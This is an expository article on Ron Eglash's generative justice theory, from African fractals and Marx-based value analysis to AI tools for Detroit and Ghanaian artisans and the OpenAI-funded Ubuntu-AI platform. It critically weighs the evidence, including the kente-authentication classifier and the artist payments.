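# Ron Eglash on generative justice and community-owned AI

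## From African fractals to generative justice, 1999–2016

Ron Eglash is an American scholar of mathematics, technology and culture. His book *African Fractals* (1999) documented repeating geometric patterns in African villages, textiles and hairstyles. He later developed "generative justice", the principle that those who generate value have a right to benefit from it, control how they produce it, and keep it circulating in their communities. He counts both people and ecosystems as generators of value. Since 2019 he and his colleagues have applied the principle to artificial intelligence, first in tools for artisans and then in Ubuntu-AI, a platform for African artists that OpenAI funded in 2023. They argue that AI relies on value extraction, which means taking labor, ecological or social value away from the people or ecosystems that produce it. The idea and most of the objections to it predate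 their work on AI.

Eglash earned a degree in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things, from the University of California, Los Angeles in 1981 and a master's in systems engineering in 1983, according to his *Curriculum Vita*. He worked for a year at the chip maker National Semiconductor, according to *Out of Africa* (APS News, 2000), and then entered the History of Consciousness program at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where he could combine anthropology with graduate mathematics. He finished his doctorate in 1992. In 1993–94 he went to Dakar on a Fulbright fellowship for fieldwork in West and Central Africa. He taught at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State from 1999 to 2018, when he moved to the University of Michigan's School of Information.

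His current position is slightly unclear. The notice for UC Santa Cruz's January 2026 talk *Decolonial AI* described him as director of the Center for Generative Justice and a former Michigan professor, but an undated University of Michigan directory page still lists him as a professor. The notice is probably more up to date.

### Fractals and heritage algorithms

A fractal is a shape whose parts resemble the whole at smaller and smaller scales. The German mathematician Georg Cantor made an early one by erasing the middle third of a line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on without end. The procedure is recursive, meaning each step starts with the result of the previous one.

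A cornrow is a row of Y-shaped plaits, and the braider can make each one a little smaller than the last. *Notes On Math Connections*, a teaching guide from Eglash's Culturally Situated Design Tools (CSDT) project, uses a ratio of 90 percent. If the first plait is 1 inch wide, the second is 0.9 inches and the third 0.81. Plait n is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ inches wide, so the tenth is just under 0.39 inches. If the braid went on forever, it would be self-similar, because removing the first plait would leave an exact copy of the whole braid at nine-tenths of its size. The braider can also turn each plait by a fixed angle. At ten degrees per plait, 36 plaits of equal size make a full circle, and shrinking plaits make a tightening spiral.

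Eglash calls a computational procedure found in a traditional practice a heritage algorithm. Here the procedure is to copy the plait, shrink it, shift it, turn it and repeat. His project's software lets pupils simulate the procedure and vary it. Eglash's 2021 slides, *Computing for Generative Justice*, report a test in two sections of a tenth-grade computer science class. For six days, one section used the African fractals website and the other used ordinary fractal websites. The first section scored higher afterwards, and the difference was significant at the 0.001 level. With only two sections, though, some other difference between the classes could account for part of the gap.

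### Did African designers intend the fractals?

People often told Eglash that fractals in African architecture must be unintentional, and he had started from a similar guess. In a 2007 TED talk, *The fractals at the heart of African designs* (in Amara's transcript), he recalled supposing that any indigenous society without a state would build from the bottom up and so produce such patterns without planning them. The aerial photographs he collected counted against this guess, because they showed fractal layouts in African settlements but none in Native American or South Pacific ones.

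Eglash found more direct evidence in his fieldwork. At a chief's palace laid out as rectangles within rectangles, the chief recognized the pattern at once, and the royal insignia repeated it. Visitors follow a spiral path inward and must behave more politely the further they go, so the geometry corresponds to social rank. Near Bamako in Mali, Eglash asked a craftsman why the rows of straw in his windscreens got shorter and tighter towards the top. The man explained that long, loose rows take less straw and time but let dust through, so he used tight rows higher up, where the wind is stronger. When Eglash measured the straw, the rate at which its length changed almost exactly matched the engineering formula relating wind speed to height.

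Eglash's most elaborate example is Bamana sand divination. The diviner draws four random symbols, each made of four marks that are either single (odd) or double (even). He then combines symbols mark by mark. Two matching marks give an even mark, and two different marks give an odd one. With odd written as 1 and even as 0, combining 1011 and 0010 gives 1001. By feeding the results back into the process, he generates twelve more symbols from the original four. Computers use the same arithmetic to check data for errors. Priests taught Eglash the combining rule explicitly.

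He also conceded that some African fractals are "pure intuition". When he asked people in Dakar for the rule behind a design, they told him they made it that way because it looked pretty. The evidence for intention therefore has to be judged case by case. The windscreen maker could explain his deliberate design rule, but that is not the same as having a general theory of scaling.

The mathematician James Rauff (1999), reviewing the book in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, judged it "undeniably established" that Africans produced fractals intentionally and by algorithm. Intent mattered because ethnomathematics, the study of mathematical ideas in different cultures, was then divided over whether a pattern counts as mathematics merely because a mathematician can find structure in it. Eglash sided with those who require intent. Rauff also reported the wider complaint that the field lacked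 rigor and indulged in postmodernist excess, though he considered Eglash's book part of the field's better work.

He was harder on the chapter comparing Africa with other regions, which he thought the weakest. It credited the Maya with building Teotihuacan in Mexico, and it attributed to another scholar an analysis of Australian Warlpiri sand drawings that she had never made. The claim that fractal design is distinctively African depends on this chapter. Abdul Karim Bangura (2000) was far more enthusiastic but questioned the same claim, noting that some scholars hold that all cities are fractal and that others have found fractal tilings in old European floors and in ancient Chinese art. Bangura thought the interviews with designers did much to answer this objection. The interviews are good evidence that African designers used fractals intentionally, but they cannot show that designers elsewhere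 lacked the same idea.

### From Marx to generative justice

Eglash moved from geometry to economics through a later project, which the US National Science Foundation funded for six years. In *Generative Justice*, de Rivera, Eglash and Hables Gray's editorial to a 2016 special issue of the Spanish journal *Teknokultura*, Eglash recalled that he and his colleagues, who were already teaching with heritage algorithms, worked in West African and Native American societies and in inner cities. These communities had little money but were rich in craft, ecological value and forms of expression. Conventional development would have replaced these with alienating technology. He wanted technology that strengthened them, such as solar energy for traditional African dyeing. The Center for Generative Justice lists an August 2013 talk on the difference between generative and distributive justice, and the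 full theory followed in two 2016 essays by Eglash, *Of Marx and Makers* and *An Introduction to Generative Justice*.

The theory begins with Karl Marx's idea of alienated labor. Marx contrasted skilled artisans, who take pleasure in their craft and earn their neighbors' respect, with factory workers who repeat dull tasks for low pay while the owner keeps the profit. Eglash calls the first kind of work artisanal labor, meaning skilled work that people direct themselves, in their own style and at their own pace. He then extends the idea of alienation to nature. Marx had complained that capitalist farming robs the soil because it ships crops to the cities and never returns the nutrients. Finally, Eglash extends the idea to "expressive" value, which covers speech, art, sexuality and spiritual life, and which a state can take from people just as an employer can take their labor. Extracting labor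 value results in poverty, extracting ecological value in pollution, and extracting expressive value in human rights violations.

Eglash then asks why Marx, who cared so much about alienation, wanted the state to own all the instruments of production. He finds that Marx saw centralization as the only way to redistribute wealth and thought traditional labor too inefficient to lift people above subsistence. Under state ownership, value would still leave the people who made it, and the state would hand some of it back. Eglash calls this distributive justice. Generative justice would leave value with its generators from the start and let it circulate among them unalienated, meaning that it stays with, or returns to, the people and ecosystems that produce it.

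Eglash's definition of generative justice has three parts. The first is "the universal right to generate unalienated value and directly participate in its benefits". The second is the right of value generators to create their own conditions of production, which he extends to reproductive freedom and sexual orientation. The third is the right of their communities to nurture self-sustaining paths for circulating that value. In a footnote, he worries that the word "rights" suggests enforcement from above. He would accept speaking of deeply embedded practices instead, though he grants that government regulation can help.

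Philosophers generally use "distributive justice" more broadly than Eglash does, for any principle about who should have what. The first part of his definition is distributive in that sense, since it assigns benefits to those who generate them. His contrast is really between circulation from below and redistribution from a center.

### Three diagrams of value

Eglash draws the contrast in flow charts, with double lines for unalienated value and single lines for extracted value. His chart of Iroquois (Haudenosaunee) farming around the time of the first European colonists uses only double lines. Clan mothers chose the members of the all-male tribal council and could recall them. The council distributed land to the clans, and the clan mothers organized collectives so that every family's farm had the full workforce. The fields also had their own cycle, in which bacteria on bean roots fed nitrogen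 to the corn, the corn gave the beans a stalk to climb, and broad squash leaves reduced weeds and evaporation. Families took most of the harvest, and crops from common land supplied public events.

In the chart of capitalism, single lines lead out of two boxes, "labor" and "nature". The chart doesn't show what renews the boxes from inside, such as the unpaid care that keeps a workforce alive. The chart of state communism is much the same, with central planning added. Nature gets chemical fertilizer back and workers get mass consumption, which Eglash counts as alienated returns. He therefore claims that generative justice lies at right angles to the line from capitalism to communism. Urban farming revived parts of Detroit after industry left, and the 2016 editorial credits it with relieving a food crisis in socialist Caracas too.

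The comparison is uneven because the Iroquois chart depicts institutions working as intended, while Eglash judges Soviet communism by its death toll and pollution. He says that the charts are schematic, and the choice of which lines are double is not based on any measurement.

Productivity is a harder problem, because Marx's case for extraction rested on it. Eglash answers with the example of corn. Over some 10,000 years, Native American growers bred its many varieties from teosinte, a wild grass with an edible head the size of a little finger. He also cites research in which small mixed farms raised yields without extraction. But in the editorial he co-wrote, he grants that generative systems may be less productive by the usual measures. Corn is also a favorable example, and we can infer little from it about goods that need a semiconductor plant.

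### Arduino as the test case

Arduino, the case Eglash examines at length, is a small programmable circuit board for building electronic devices. Its design is open source, so anyone may copy the board, change it and sell the result, provided they credit Arduino and release their own design on the same terms. By 2014 Arduino had sold about 1.2 million boards, and independent copies roughly doubled that total.

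Eglash divides the production of these devices into three cycles. In the extractive cycle, factories make chips and bare circuit boards with monotonous, low-paid labor. In the gift cycle, hobbyists, artists and activists share designs for free, including those for pollution sensors and low-cost medical devices that nurses can build. The hybrid cycle combines the two, and its main example is SparkFun, a US company that buys mass-produced boards, pays its own staff for skilled work and publishes its designs. SparkFun makes the LilyPad, a version of Arduino that can be sewn into fabric. The LilyPad's designer, Leah Buechley, found a statistically significant rise in women's participation among Arduino hobbyists.

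Critics argue that the gift cycle hides extraction in the factory. According to Eglash, the Marxist scholars Samir Chopra and Scott Dexter think only the extraction on the assembly line matters, and they see the return of craft-like work as a symptom of late capitalism that keeps workers from rebelling. Eglash also reports that the writer Evgeny Morozov ridicules the hope that open-source platforms are more than self-delusion compared with ordinary politics.

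Eglash replies that this overlooks the hybrid cycle, where people earn a living from work that is largely their own. He quotes a SparkFun assembly technician who kept crossing the hallway to question the engineers and ended up designing test equipment, though this is one employee's testimony on the company's own website. His examples of cooperative ownership are stronger evidence. He points to taxi cooperatives in Colorado and New Jersey that use apps much as Uber does but belong to their unionized drivers. In *Of Marx and Makers*, he also cites Kuapa Kokoo, a Ghanaian cooperative of 65,000 cocoa farmers that held 45 percent of the chocolate company Divine and spent the profits on village water, health and schools.

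Eglash concedes that much crowdsourced labor is exploitative, that Arduino has not reached worker ownership, and that SparkFun still has bosses and depends on factory components. Cutting out corporations can also leave the generators of value worse off. He cites a study of five groups in the Amazon that harvested forest products such as Brazil nuts. When they tried to process the harvest themselves without corporate partners, income, gender equality and cultural activity all fell.

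In Teknokultura's open reviews of *An Introduction to Generative Justice*, one referee recommended acceptance, two asked for revisions, largely because of the paper's length and density, and a fourth, Reviewer D, objected at length. Reviewer D wanted criteria for telling progressive uses of technology from those that merely extend the market, asked who profits from Arduino, and called Eglash's answer "weak and unconvincing". The journal notes that Eglash made important changes before publication, so this criticism may not apply to the final text. But the published conclusion still lists the same problem among the theory's greatest challenges: how to distinguish real economic democracy from businesses that exploit its appeal.

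### Who decides, and how much must return

The definition suggests that the people who generate value, and their communities, decide what counts as value, but it has no rule for settling disputes among them. An Arduino device includes the work of a factory worker in China, a SparkFun assembler, an engineer and a hobbyist who wrote free code. All four have a claim, and Eglash does not rank the claims or set shares. Ecosystems add another difficulty because someone has to speak for them.

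The theory also doesn't specify how much value must return to those who generate it. *Of Marx and Makers* calls for minimizing extraction but sets no threshold. Eglash rules out using abstractions such as money to mark where alienation begins, although money might supply a common unit. He leaves open whether local currencies could circulate without obstructing unalienated value. De Rivera and colleagues are more confident, writing that generative justice makes it possible to measure how fairly benefits circulate. One article in their special issue used entropy, a statistical measure of diversity, to track how much code people of different races and genders contributed to open-source projects, but that measure doesn't cover what each contributor is owed.

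Eglash suggests that eight principles from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage shared fisheries and irrigation systems, could serve as ground rules for generative justice. They include the users' right to change their own rules. He repeats her warning against treating the principles as a universal remedy. They are the closest thing to a procedure for helping a community decide on shares, but they leave the size of the shares to the community.

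## AI tools for artisans, 2019–2025

Eglash looked to automation to improve productivity, a weak point of generative justice. In *Automation for the artisanal economy*, Eglash, Robert and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI, robots and sensors could make small craft businesses more profitable and less wasteful while leaving the satisfying part of the work to people. They answered the objection that artisanal production could never match the volume of factory goods with "one can only hope it does not". They expected AI to eliminate millions of jobs, but thought craft had some inherent "immunity" and might even absorb workers from other industries, since buyers value a handmade textile because a person made it.

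Eglash and his colleagues wanted automation to add to workers' skills. Factory owners had often used machines to reduce those skills, because unskilled workers are easier to control. The group therefore thought that artisans' software should be easy to start using but open enough to reward learning, and that AI should only advise.

Their evidence came from small trials. African American high school students in a cosmetology program coded braiding patterns, which the researchers printed onto 3D mannequin heads for local salons. Stylists there then asked to take part and learned to test the acidity of hair products with Arduino boards. Anishinaabe students from the Great Lakes region also designed on screen but preferred to build by hand, taping paper printouts to wood as templates. In Ghana, makers of batik (cloth patterned with wax) wanted to replace their latex stamps, which don't decompose,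 so the researchers grew stamps from fungus-based foam in 3D-printed molds.

An earlier experiment by other researchers had found that people on a mixed human–robot team preferred to let the robot allocate tasks. Eglash and colleagues concluded that no single division of labor suits everyone, and that artisans should pick from a "cookbook" of combinations. They called this a hint for future research, which is a fair description because the groups differed in age, craft and equipment as well as culture, and the trials can't show which difference mattered. The trials also involved very little AI, which the 2019 paper mostly proposed as a way to match suppliers and detect fakes.

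Some trials went badly. The fungus foam was less porous than latex, so the batik makers had to dip their stamps more often and still got a fainter transfer, according to the Center for Generative Justice's *Artisanal Futures* page. In Kumasi, Ghana, artisans made a cloth cover for a locally built vending machine, using ink from sustainably harvested bark, but the workshop that built the machine chose imported blue paint instead. Eglash and colleagues accepted that choice as a drawback of local control.

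### Spotting fake kente

Craft is immune to automation only if buyers can tell what is handmade. Cheap imitations helped cut the number of people weaving pashmina shawls by hand from over 100,000 in 2007 to about 10,000 in 2017, according to a news report that Robinson, Eglash and colleagues (2020) cite in *Authente-Kente*. The paper is about kente, a Ghanaian cloth with bright geometric patterns. Factories print these patterns on ordinary fabric and sell it for less than weavers can. The researchers had seen tourists in large markets fail to grasp the difference between printed and woven kente.

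Kashmir's government set up a $6 million testing facility for pashmina and issued a seal with a microchip, but those shawls can sell for $1,000 each. Kente is much cheaper, and a seller could move a weaver's barcode to a factory print. Robinson and colleagues therefore proposed a phone app that would assess the cloth from a photograph.

The researchers started with images of 16 cloths, eight handwoven and eight printed, and cut 125 small squares, or swatches, from each. To imitate tourists' snapshots, they randomly rotated the 2,000 swatches, shifted their colors slightly and added faint shadows. They then fed the swatches to MobileNet, a neural network small enough to run on a phone, which other researchers had already trained to recognize objects. MobileNet turned each swatch into more than 62,000 numbers describing its visual features. This was far too many to learn from with so few examples,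 so the researchers compressed them to 375. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to classify each swatch as handwoven or printed based on those 375 numbers.

The researchers tested the model on 500 swatches from cloths that were not in its training data. It classified 88 percent of them correctly, above the 60 percent minimum the researchers had set in advance, and did equally well on handwoven and printed swatches.

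The 500 test swatches came from only four cloths, with 125 swatches from each. The model may also have partly learned differences between the photographs instead of the difference between weaving and printing, because seven of the eight handwoven cloths were museum pieces, while the researchers photographed all the printed ones themselves. They kept the lighting similar, but the images ranged from 633 pixels across for one museum piece to 2,981 for one of the prints. A swatch 224 pixels wide would cover about a third of the first cloth's width and a thirteenth of the second's.

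Even if the 88 percent figure held up, the app's verdicts would be unreliable in some markets. Robinson and colleagues imagine 500 cloths, of which 5 percent, or 25, are fake. The model would catch 22 of these, but it would also flag 12 percent of the 475 genuine cloths, or 57. Only about 28 percent of its "fake" verdicts would be right (their rounded figures give 29), and each wrong one could lose a weaver a sale. In a market full of prints, where only 5 percent of the cloths were genuine, most "authentic" verdicts would be wrong. The researchers suggest correcting for this with local data on how common fakes are.

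They also had a more ambitious plan for the app to identify the pattern, explain its meaning and show a video of the weaver at work. This fits generative justice better than a verdict alone, since it would restore some of the contact between maker and buyer. But the 2020 experiment was a laboratory mockup without tourists or weavers, so it provides no evidence about sales or income. Kente has since won legal recognition, though Fekpe reported in *Protecting the Cloth, Rewarding the Craft* (2026) that weavers would need collective standards and business support to make a living from it. One man who had taken up the craft 21 years earlier was thinking of moving to Burkina Faso.

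### Artisanal Futures in Detroit

The group's longest trial took place in Detroit, where the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for a project called Artisanal Futures. *Race, Gender and Class Equity in the Future of Work* (Eglash, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) described a first year of workshops with 15 artisans. The initial group eventually had 20 business owners, all African American and 60 percent women, according to *Computing for Community-Based Economies* (Robinson, Eglash and colleagues, 2025). Other participants were in Ghana. The Detroit owners included barbers, caterers, jewelers, clothing makers, solar installers and urban farmers. The researchers chose people who already practiced mutual aid or seemed sympathetic to generative justice, because they wanted the project itself to resemble the economy it was meant to create. This selection makes it hard to generalize the results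 to other small businesses.

In *AI governance through fractal scaling*, Eglash, Nayebare and colleagues (2024) studied AI at three levels. In the workshop, they asked how AI could work with laser cutters, 3D printers and soil sensors to improve production without spoiling the work. Between businesses, they asked whether it could create new links, such as farms growing materials for fashion designers. For consumers, they imagined AI agents that would steer shoppers towards local and sustainable goods and help them form buying groups.

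Much of what the artisans needed was more basic. One farm, TheJoyProject, spent its technology money on solar power and water pumps, and the researchers then won a local grant for five more systems that supplied solar power and collected rain. Small farms without electricity or running water could use digital sensors and pump controls only after they had these systems. The first-year report also found that artisans needed training, solar panels and rain harvesting before digital tools were much use.

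Dabl's MBAD African Bead Museum comes closest to a business we can follow through all three levels. In production, the researchers worked with the museum on an "African Futurist" greenhouse. Members of a workshop in Kumasi simulated traditional African architecture for it, Detroit residents learned construction on the job, and young interns built automatic controls. The greenhouse made it possible to grow food, indigo for dye, and African seeds to sell as beads. Robinson and colleagues believe the community might have rejected a greenhouse presented simply as a way to raise productivity, though they didn't test this.

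The next step was to connect the museum with other producers. Art students and interns helped create a line of jewelry for the museum from copper wire in electronic waste. They also laser-cut recycled wood into designs based on heritage algorithms and colored it with indigo or turmeric. People still picked out the copper by hand. Robinson and colleagues proposed an AI service that could suggest other waste materials, such as wire coat hangers from dry cleaners, and explain how to adapt the jewelry to steel.

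The evidence does not cover the museum's customers. The Center for Generative Justice announced that the wooden pieces would soon go on sale at the museum but gave no sales figures. AI guidance for shoppers was still a plan. None of the museum's products needed AI, although the greenhouse and the jewelry show how a small business might use waste and local crops.

To reduce what businesses pay outside companies, the group also explored cheaper card payments, electronic forms for food benefits, and a delivery system that growers would own. These tools could bring a quick return, which the researchers thought necessary to keep people involved. The Center for Generative Justice hoped Detroit designers would experiment with AI-generated patterns that Ghanaian weavers would choose from and weave.

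### What the artisans gained

Robinson and colleagues list several benefits in the workshop, including a wider range of products, faster or less tedious work, and new contacts with other artisans. They call these benefits provisional because the examples were few or unfinished. They had fewer results on trade between businesses, and for the wider community they offer only "some visions". They report no measured effect on income, output or sustainability. The first-year report mentions an increase in technical skills and interest but does not quantify it.

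Robinson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that computing at several scales "can and has fostered egalitarian community-based economies". Their case studies show that artisans in a poor city could help design new tools and make new things with them, but not that computing has fostered such economies. To show that a local economy had changed, the researchers would need at least sales records from before and after, and preferably a comparison with similar businesses that got no help. They propose to measure whether the ratio of alienated to unalienated value falls, but they would rely on researchers' interpretation to judge this, and they report no figures for the ratio.

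There is also surprisingly little on which parts of their work the Detroit artisans wanted to keep doing themselves. Robinson and colleagues warn that computers can threaten both the pleasure of craft and its appeal to buyers, but they don't list the tasks that artisans refused to hand over. One textile artisan got a ceiling projector that shone digital patterns onto cloth, which replaced the tedious step of paper tracing and left the rest of the work unchanged. The Anishinaabe students in the 2019 paper are still the clearest example of a preference for handwork.

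Eglash and four colleagues interpreted the Detroit work more politically in *Computational reparations as generative justice* (2024). They trace "reparations" to Latin roots that together mean "to make generative once again", and argue that transferring money alone cannot repair the damage from extraction and that reparations should also establish generative justice. The researchers worked mainly with Detroit's Black-owned urban farms, textile businesses and hair salons, along with worker collectives, and introduced sensors, digital fabrication, AI and online applications. They write in the abstract that these tools can help restore lost flows of value, but the abstract includes no figures for income or output.

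The argument has some force, because a family that receives a payment may still have to sell through the same platforms and borrow from the same banks. But money also lets recipients decide for themselves what they need, an advantage the summary doesn't address. TheJoyProject used its technology money this way when it bought pumps and solar power. A trial that gave some businesses tools and others the equivalent in cash would be informative.

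### Full stack decolonization

Programmers call the layers of a computer system, from the hardware up to the software people use, a "stack". Eglash applied the word to economies in a 2022 keynote, *AI at Africa's Crossroads*, and called for "full stack decolonization". The idea is that extraction can happen at any layer, so removing it from one is not enough. Freely shared code and Arduino's free designs, for example, still depend on extractive chip factories. Robinson and colleagues call the result an "illusion of liberation online".

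They give examples from other layers, such as a worker-owned shop that keeps the value of its labor but strengthens Facebook's dominance by selling through it. Even reusing waste can support the overproduction that created it. Eglash (2022) adds in *Computing for generative justice decolonizing the circular economy* that recycling plastic releases microplastics, just as other plastic processes do.

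By this standard, the group's own projects are far from decolonized. Authente-Kente used a neural network from Google. The Detroit work depended on NSF money, University of Michigan staff and students, and purchased machines. The students cut their wooden designs with high-powered university lasers, and the group hoped to adapt the technique to weaker lasers that the museum could install. Robinson and colleagues decided against building a community-owned server farm because it was beyond their means.

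They acknowledge much of this, writing that any community project will almost certainly depend on extraction somewhere in its supply chain, and that insisting on avoiding it entirely would leave the project unable to compete with corporations that profit from extraction and large scale. They prefer "deliberative evolution", in which communities run small experiments, discuss the results and gradually reduce extraction. They also complain that public research money already tends to benefit wealthy corporations, and that funders avoid grassroots experiments with AI because of obstacles that such funding could help remove.

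This is a reasonable defense of starting with impure tools. It would be more convincing if the authors had said which dependencies should end first and shown that any of them was shrinking. They say the greatest limitation at the community level is the labor and maintenance of running a shared platform, and they suggest automated moderation and small fees from software developers who use the platform's data. They don't estimate how much the fees would raise or whether that money could keep the platform going after the grant ends.

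## Ubuntu-AI and payment for African artists, 2023–2025

Ubuntu-AI is a website where African artists and designers upload their work, with the aim that anyone who trains AI on it should pay them. In Detroit, Eglash and his colleagues had studied how AI could help artisans. With Ubuntu-AI they turned to artisans' contributions to AI, since companies train their systems on pictures and texts that other people made. OpenAI funded the project in 2023. The name comes from ubuntu, a southern African ethic which holds that people become persons through their relations with others.

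### The case against generative AI

Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues (2023), in *Interim Report for Ubuntu-AI*, argue that AI threatens to increase the extraction of value from nature, workers and communities. All three can renew themselves, but only up to a point. The researchers compare workers worn out by dull, low-paid tasks, and communities whose attention and data are exploited by social media, to a forest cleared faster than it can regrow. AI adds a large carbon footprint. It relies on people who write and score test questions at a stressful pace for low pay, and who sometimes have to look at disturbing material. Its makers also take images and texts without permission. The researchers don't estimate the size of any of these harms, so they organize familiar complaints without adding evidence.

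The taking of images puts artists in what the researchers call the AI double bind. An artist can let AI companies use her work without pay, or keep it out of their data and be absent from what AI shows the world. A single informal test in 2023 illustrates this absence. The researchers asked an unnamed AI website for sample questions about African art, and almost all the questions it suggested were about Europe, including one about when African art began to influence Picasso.

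The double bind assumes that people will increasingly learn about art through AI and that AI can't show what it hasn't trained on. The first assumption has held up well. The second is weaker now that chatbots can search the web and find an artist's page without having trained on her pictures. The bind also affects a community more than most of its members. If one weaver withholds her pictures, the way AI generally depicts kente hardly changes, but it could change a great deal if most weavers withheld theirs.

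A common proposal is a data dividend, which pays people for the use of their data. Nayebare and colleagues object that the payments are too small, because data is valuable to a company only in bulk. If companies paid $40,000 into a fund with 40,000 contributors, each contributor would get $1, which wouldn't cover the cost of sending it. In their 2024 paper on AI governance, Eglash and colleagues add that data dividends carry a risk of manipulation and that art is more than data, because it expresses its maker's creativity. They prefer licensing, which lets an artist charge for a particular use of a particular work.

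The division is correct, but the $40,000 is only an example. A fund a thousand times larger would pay everyone $1,000. The size of the dividend depends partly on how much companies have to pay, which depends on the law and the artists' bargaining power.

Eglash and colleagues are not optimistic about the law. They cite the legal scholar David Opderbeck, who argues that US courts allowed some kinds of mass copying on the assumption that it wouldn't hurt artists' sales. Generative AI can hurt sales by competing with the artists whose work it learned from. But large companies can buy access to huge archives, as OpenAI did with Shutterstock and the Associated Press, and strict rules might mainly keep out smaller competitors. US law remains unsettled. According to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026), two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June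 2025, but in September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw case summaries to train a rival legal search tool was not fair use. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

### What OpenAI asked for

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI should follow. Its sample questions included when a chatbot should give medical advice and how varied the pictures should be when a user asks an image generator for "a CEO". Each team had to involve at least 500 people, and the results would not bind OpenAI. The company wanted online methods that could scale up, even though it expected to lose some of the benefits of meeting in person. It restricted the grants to model behavior because it could test changes in behavior directly. It acknowledged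 that the public might also deliberate on AI's economic impact and how its benefits are distributed, but left these questions out of the program.

Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's review of the results, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Most of the ten winners did roughly what the call described. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) found that almost all the projects were variations on Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on one another's to find points of agreement.

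In *Ubuntu-AI*, an undated article from the University of Michigan's Stamps School of Art & Design, Eglash recalls that OpenAI had asked for deliberation on matters such as which questions AI should refuse. His team instead proposed studying how to democratize the economics of AI, ideally by giving ownership of it to "the grassroots". They reasoned that agreed rules for chatbots would achieve little if a few corporations or states used AI to control jobs and markets. OpenAI agreed to the proposal.

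The researchers chose Africa because they believe colonial injustice entitles Africans to reparations, and because continuing economic exploitation leaves African artists especially exposed to the double bind. Micheal Nayebare, a Michigan doctoral student from Uganda, coded the platform. The team also included researchers at universities in Uganda and Kenya.

### How an artwork goes through the platform

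Artists can join only by invitation from a local organization, such as an artists' association or a textile guild, which keeps a list of genuine makers. Nayebare and colleagues chose this arrangement because they couldn't have vetted every applicant themselves. It makes fraud harder, but it leaves out makers who don't belong to any organization and gives the organizations power over who gets paid.

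The basket maker publicly posts a picture of her basket and a description of how she made it and what it is for. Visitors who click on the picture find a link to where she sells her work, which might be a gallery or, for a poorer artist, the local organization. They can also use a contact form to negotiate a price for the basket or a license for its image. Nayebare and colleagues imagine a designer who uses AI to turn African baskets into futuristic buildings, like those in the *Black Panther* films, and pays the basket maker for the style. Someone else might want a sharper picture for a book, or a live weaving demonstration for a class.

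The researchers also ask the basket maker to write questions that people might ask an AI system and whose answers could lead them to her work. One example is which plants supply the dyes for adinkra, a Ghanaian cloth. The researchers planned to use these questions to test a language model based on the platform's data. Companies usually pay strangers poorly for this kind of testing, but the basket maker would have her own reason to do it well.

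Her reason might also distort the test, because she could prefer an answer that mentions her over a more accurate one. Nayebare and colleagues foresaw that some contributors would add false or irrelevant material to get noticed. They called this "a good problem to have", since the usual solution is to monitor workers and limit their choices. They compared the platform to Wikipedia but let contributors decide whether to adopt Wikipedia's requirement for outside sources. Until contributors decide, the main check on quality is the local organizations, which vet the makers but not their writing.

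The last step was to sell access to the whole collection to AI companies, which would have to pay into a fund for the contributors. Eglash and colleagues later promised the artists all the net profit from such licensing. Because net profit is what remains after costs, a small platform could keep this promise and still pay the artists nothing.

### Who paid the artists

The team started the fund with $40,000 from its grant. In the interim report, dated September 29, 2023, it planned a lottery that would pay $1,000 to an "artist of the week" for 40 weeks. Nayebare and colleagues justified the lottery as a way to avoid tiny dividends and as a modern version of pooling resources, which they considered part of ubuntu in practice.

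A lottery saves the cost of sending thousands of small payments, but it doesn't raise the average payment. With 40,000 contributors, a ticket would still be worth $1 on average, and at least 39,960 people would get nothing. A lottery also differs from the rotating savings groups that are common in Africa, where every member gets the pot in turn. The researchers admitted that a lottery sounded impersonal, and they planned to let groups combine their tickets and share any winnings.

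The team may have dropped the lottery. *Ubuntu-AI* (Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues, 2023), a web version of the report, doesn't mention one and reports that over $40,000 has been distributed to artisans so far. It has the same 2023 citation as the original but describes a newer tool, so the authors probably revised it later. Under the original schedule, the team could not have paid out $40,000 by the end of September 2023, because OpenAI had planned to notify the winning teams on July 14, which left time for only about 11 weekly prizes, or $11,000.

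The Stamps School later counted 400 contributors from Nigeria, Ghana, Uganda, South Africa, Kenya, Namibia and Côte d'Ivoire. That was fewer than the 500 participants in OpenAI's original call, although the company had accepted a different kind of project. If the team had divided $40,000 equally among the 400, each would have received $100. The researchers don't explain how they divided the money.

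The payments were significant for the artists, but they came from a research grant, so they don't test the main economic idea, which is that AI companies will pay for data they can't take for free. Neither the researchers nor the Stamps School has reported that any company has bought access to the collection. Even a company willing to pay for images might see little need for work by 400 people when it can license a commercial archive. The platform would have more bargaining power if it offered something the archives lack, which might include the makers' own descriptions of their methods.

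### Was there a traceable model?

Moats and Ganguly describe Ubuntu-AI as a custom image generator that "would be consensually trained" on the artists' work. They say a new design could trace every output to particular artists, which would allow credit or payment. The interim report describes a platform for collecting data and plans for testing a model, but it doesn't include this design or any model trained on the images. Moats and Ganguly interviewed someone from the team, so they may have been describing what the team intended to build.

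Another possible source of the claim is neural style transfer, which the team did use. This technique applies the style of one picture to another. In *How Does AI Work as a Creative Tool?*, a lesson from Eglash's teaching project CSDT, pupils can, for example, apply the style of kente or mud cloth to a portrait of Frederick Douglass. The African textile makers agreed to this educational use, and in return the project helped them set up an online store.

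In the original form of the technique, an image-recognition network analyzes the base picture and the style picture. Software then repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its layout resembles the base picture and its colors and textures resemble the style picture. The user has to choose the style picture, so the software can easily record whose work it was. Eglash and colleagues gave this as a reason for using the technique.

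Tracing an output to its sources is much harder when a model has trained on thousands of pictures. Each picture slightly alters the same set of numbers inside the model, and the output comes with no list of the pictures that influenced it most. Even with style transfer, the record covers only the artwork the user picked, not the large collection of other people's photographs that the recognition network has usually learned from.

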